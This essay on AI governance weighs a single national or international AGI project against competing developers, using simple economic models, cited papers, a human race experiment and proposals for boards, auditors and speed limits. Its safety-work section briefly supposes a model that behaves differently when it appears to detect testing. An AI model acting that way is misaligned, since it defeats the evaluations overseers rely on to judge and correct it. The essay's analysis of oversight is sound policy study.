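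Oversight is weaker in *Building CERN for AI*, a European proposal from the Centre for Future Generations. Two independent expert boards would advise the project, but the member countries would keep ultimate control and could presumably ignore the advice. The name refers to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run together. According to *A CERN for AI is a distraction, push for an IAEA instead*, the Simon Institute found 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI", some of which would test models rather than build them.

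### Safety work that nobody has to list

Suppose an engineer notices that a model behaves differently when it appears to detect that it is being tested, and wants a month to find out why. No law mentions this work. A company competing with others could lose its lead in that month, so its managers have a reason to refuse. A single project would have no rivals to fall behind, so the work would only delay it by a month.

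A single project also would not have to turn its safety work into something an inspector can check. Competing developers need precise rules because each wants proof that the others are accepting the same burden. A single project could spend money on a vague worry, or drop a test that was no longer useful, without giving anyone else an advantage. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly argues that one project could decide once which levels of danger require training to stop, without fearing that the developer with the weakest safeguards would get ahead.

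Reworking the two-developer example shows how much this might matter. A single developer has 100 units and values safety as before, at (V/32)(ln c + ln u). Its sponsors still want results soon, so it values speed at (V/16) ln s. One more unit of speed adds V/(16s), while one more unit of uncovered safety adds V/(32u). These are equal when speed gets twice as many units as uncovered safety. The same holds for covered safety, so the developer chooses c = u = 25 and s = 50, compared with 10, 10 and 80 for each of the two rivals.

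| Situation | Value of speed | c | u | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | (V/16) ln s | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| No rival, floor of 30 | (V/16) ln s | 30 | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| No rival, floor of 45 | (V/16) ln s | 45 | 18.3 | 36.7 |
| Distant outside rival | (V/8) ln s | 16.7 | 16.7 | 66.7 |
| Close outside rival | (V/4) ln s | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Close outside rival, floor of 30 | (V/4) ln s | 30 | 7.8 | 62.2 |

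A floor of 30 lowers the single project's uncovered safety only slightly, to 23.3, mostly because the project already spends 25 on covered safety and needs just 5 more units. A third of those units come from uncovered safety. In the race, only a ninth of the extra units did, because speed took up most of the budget and most of the units came from there. A floor of 45 requires 20 extra units from the project, as many as the floor of 30 required from the rivals, and it cuts uncovered safety by 6.7, compared with 2.2 in the race. A single project may therefore be more prone to substitution than a racing company, but it still ends up with over twice as much uncovered safety because it starts with so much more.

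All of the gain comes from weaker pressure for speed. If a foreign project is close behind, speed may be worth (V/4) ln s again, in which case the single developer would divide its budget exactly as the two rivals did. Sponsors who badly want a result before the next election could have the same effect even without a rival.

### Whether fewer developers are safer

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, merging firms shifts resources from speed back towards safety. Merging also pools the firms' resources. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. Extra resources make AGI less likely to end in catastrophe if the number of firms is below the critical number at which they start to race at an expected loss, presumably because a firm that expects to gain from AGI wants to survive to enjoy it. With more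 firms than that, extra resources make catastrophe more likely.

This complicates proposals to restrict computing power. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists who built the model, told UChicago Harris that the answer can be to limit the number of competitors and then support the rest, so they have the resources for both safety and progress.

A merger need not slow the technology down, though. If the two developers in the example pooled their budgets and had no outside rival, they would have 200 units and choose c = u = 50 and s = 100. The joint project would have five times as much safety as each developer had before, and speed would rise from 80 to 100. MacAskill's larger training runs would have a similar effect.

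An earlier model by one of the same economists, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), gives a different answer about the number of competitors. Players compete for a prize through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises when there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. In this model, merging five companies into two would make things worse, while merging them into one would remove the problem.

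Adding a third developer to the two-developer example can either lower or raise the share of its budget that each developer spends on speed. If each developer's stake in safety stays the same, that share falls slightly, from 80 to 78 percent, because each now has a smaller chance of winning. If its stake in safety shrinks along with its expected share of the prize, spending on speed rises to 84 percent of the budget. The effect therefore depends on whether a developer with a smaller chance of winning still has as much to lose from an accident.

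The disagreement matters for a national project. If all the American developers merged and faced one Chinese project, two competitors would remain. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues' model suggests that this would be safer than having many, but in Polborn's model two is the number that produces the most recklessness. Both models support a project that includes every serious competitor.

A public project can also compete with private developers instead of replacing them. UChicago Harris reports that a government project that put safety ahead of speed could encourage private companies to be more careful. European countries have agreed to set up a public-private laboratory for frontier models, with more than €1 billion in initial funding and a planned start in the second quarter of 2027. But Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes its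 purpose as reducing reliance on American and Chinese providers. If the laboratory tries to catch up quickly, it will add to the competition.

### How people behaved in a race experiment

Models like these assume that developers calculate their best strategy. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people actually behave. They paired 338 people recruited online to play rival companies. In each round, a participant chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also gave a higher payoff in that round, whatever the opponent did.

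The game lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever had gone furthest won a prize worth far more than the payments for any single round, but a winner could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, and half that for one who had chosen it half the time.

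The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People did not choose Safe noticeably more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent instead of 60, and those who were more cautious about money were not noticeably more careful in the race. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied each other. When the two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, the odds that this player would switch to Unsafe were about 80 percent higher if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

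The finding in the title is less secure. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a participant was ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was only just statistically significant, and not significant when the researchers did not account for how participants had played in the first round. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that those ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

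Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would act without one. Some might have chosen Unsafe anyway, since it paid more in each round. A setback harmed only the person who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would harm others too. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that one careless developer makes others less careful, but only weak evidence that a single project would be safe.

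### Problems that a single project would keep or create

Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of measured and unmeasured work can arise without a rival. A single project would still have managers who set deadlines and promote people for results they can see, as the weapons plants did. A team that has to get a model past four checkpoints will probably prepare for the questions it expects from the board, and has less reason to look for dangers the board has not thought of. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that, without strong safeguards, an organisation's incentives will favour people whose safety assessments are less cautious.

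The project's owners may also have reasons to hurry. In MacAskill's draft, member countries receive profits in proportion to their investment, so the governments that vote on when to deploy a model would also earn money from it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out when a company without competitors would choose the best time for society. It does so only if

(harm to others) / (harm the company pays for) = (benefit to customers) / (the company's profit)

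For example, suppose a safe model brings customers three dollars of benefit for every dollar of profit. The company receives a quarter of the total benefit, so it has the right incentives only if it also pays for a quarter of any harm. If it pays for less, it is too willing to deploy early. A government project could be in this position if the law protected it from most claims.

The incentives may be worse with a foreign rival. *The Suicide Region* (2025) uses another economic model to conclude that a race stops only when the developers themselves bear the losses from ruin, and it calculates how much private liability this would take. A court can make a company pay for at least some of the damage it causes, but it is hard to see who could make two racing governments do the same.

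A single project would also rely on one set of methods. Suppose that every developer has a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw that its own tests cannot find. With one project, the chance of a disaster is 10 percent. With three developers whose flaws are independent, the chance that at least one has a flaw is 27 percent, but the chance that all three do is only 0.1 percent. The single project is much safer if one flawed model is enough to cause a catastrophe, but three developers are safer if a sound model from another developer can detect the flawed one or limit the damage.

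Real developers probably fall in between, because they use similar methods and their systems' flaws are unlikely to be independent. Choi and colleagues treat this similarity as a danger in itself. When two firms' technologies share the same risks, each firm is more likely to release its own too early, because if one technology turns out to be safe, the other probably is too, which makes being first worth more.

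Competitors also provide comparisons. Researchers could measure the effects of clean air rules because some factories faced lighter rules. OpenAI invited evaluators into the company a month after Anthropic did. With only one project, outsiders would find it harder to tell whether a two-week test was short or a safety team was too small. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm can learn from its rival's release whether its own technology is likely to be safe, although both may release too late because each is waiting for the other. A single project could recreate some of this by having two teams work separately with different methods, but the managers who paid for both might be tempted to cut one.

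### Boards, auditors and off switches

Defenders of a single project can reply that most of these problems come from bad design. The safety board for the American weapons plants could only make recommendations, whereas the board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could forbid a training run. She would also have a separate team estimate the risk at each checkpoint, without deciding how to respond. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended clearly distinguishing between assessing risks and managing them, but it did not want to separate the staff completely because the two groups might communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate them anyway, since fear of foreign rivals could distort the estimates.

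Of Hastings-Woodhouse's proposals, internal auditors are the most relevant to safety measures that regulation does not cover. They would check whether the project followed its own rules and look for risks that the rules had missed. They could therefore ask why nobody had tested for a particular danger, which an audit under Illinois's law need not do. She suggests a special inspector general for the project, like the one Congress created to oversee spending on the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

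Staff who disagreed with a decision could take their case to a panel outside their chain of command and stay anonymous by having someone else represent them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar procedure. This could help with doubts that fit no reporting category, but only if staff use it, and the Boeing representatives who knew about the ten-second test apparently never told the FAA.

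Finding independent people is harder. If the project hired most of the country's leading AI researchers, few would be left to inspect it, and many of those might hope to work there later. Hastings-Woodhouse would recruit board members from independent safety organisations such as METR, and from a federal AI testing centre. She acknowledges that worries about foreign competitors could influence even the board's judgement.

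*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes that an international organisation control most frontier computing power in a few secure facilities, which each member state could monitor. States could respond to dangerous work with steps ranging from a shared off switch to, in extreme cases, intervention by one country alone. These powers would give outsiders the leverage that the EPA lacked at Rocky Flats. But a state could also claim a safety problem to stop work that threatened its interests, and other states might resist.

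### A limit on speed that leaves developers separate

A government could also leave the companies separate and limit their speed. If a law held both rivals in the example to a speed of 50, each would have 50 units left to divide between the two kinds of safety. Each would choose c = u = 25, the same as a single project without outside rivals.

Unlike the members of a single project, the rivals would still want to go faster. At that point, a developer would gain four times as much from one more unit of speed as it would lose from one less unit of safety, so someone would have to watch both companies closely. A single project also needs enforcement, because someone has to make sure that nobody trains a frontier model outside it.

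If a government limits speed to 50 and adds a floor of 30 on covered safety, the two rivals' uncovered safety falls from 25 to 20. They are still far better off than with the floor alone, which left uncovered safety at 7.8. But the 5 extra units of covered safety all come out of uncovered safety, because both developers still want to go as fast as the law allows. A single project would take most of those units from speed and keep uncovered safety at 23.3. Lawmakers who adopt a speed limit may therefore want to lower it slightly whenever they add a demanding safety requirement.

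The most ambitious recent plans for a common limit are international. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes how decisive action by the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the plan an arms control deal, under which each country could take the time it needs for safety without worrying that the other would cut corners and race ahead. Progress would continue under the plan, and according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy in the scenario still roughly doubles every year.

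*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, goes further and proposes halting dangerous advances until they can proceed safely, while people keep access to current, safe applications. A common limit like this could deal with the foreign rival directly, as Gan's model would also require. MacAskill's project would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because he presumes the US would refuse. He lists racing or conflict with China as a possible downside.

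Separate developers would also keep using different methods, and inspectors could compare them. But they would duplicate each other's work and treat their safety findings as trade secrets, and each would have to prove to the others that it was keeping to the limit. MacAskill tentatively prefers an international project to regulated private companies. His main hesitations are that the project would be an unusual form of government, that bureaucracy could lead to worse decisions, and that the project could concentrate too much power.

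The order in which governments try these approaches may also matter. A country that begins with a common limit can still merge its developers later if they keep breaking that limit. Splitting up a single project would be much harder, because one organisation would already control the researchers, computers and most capable models.
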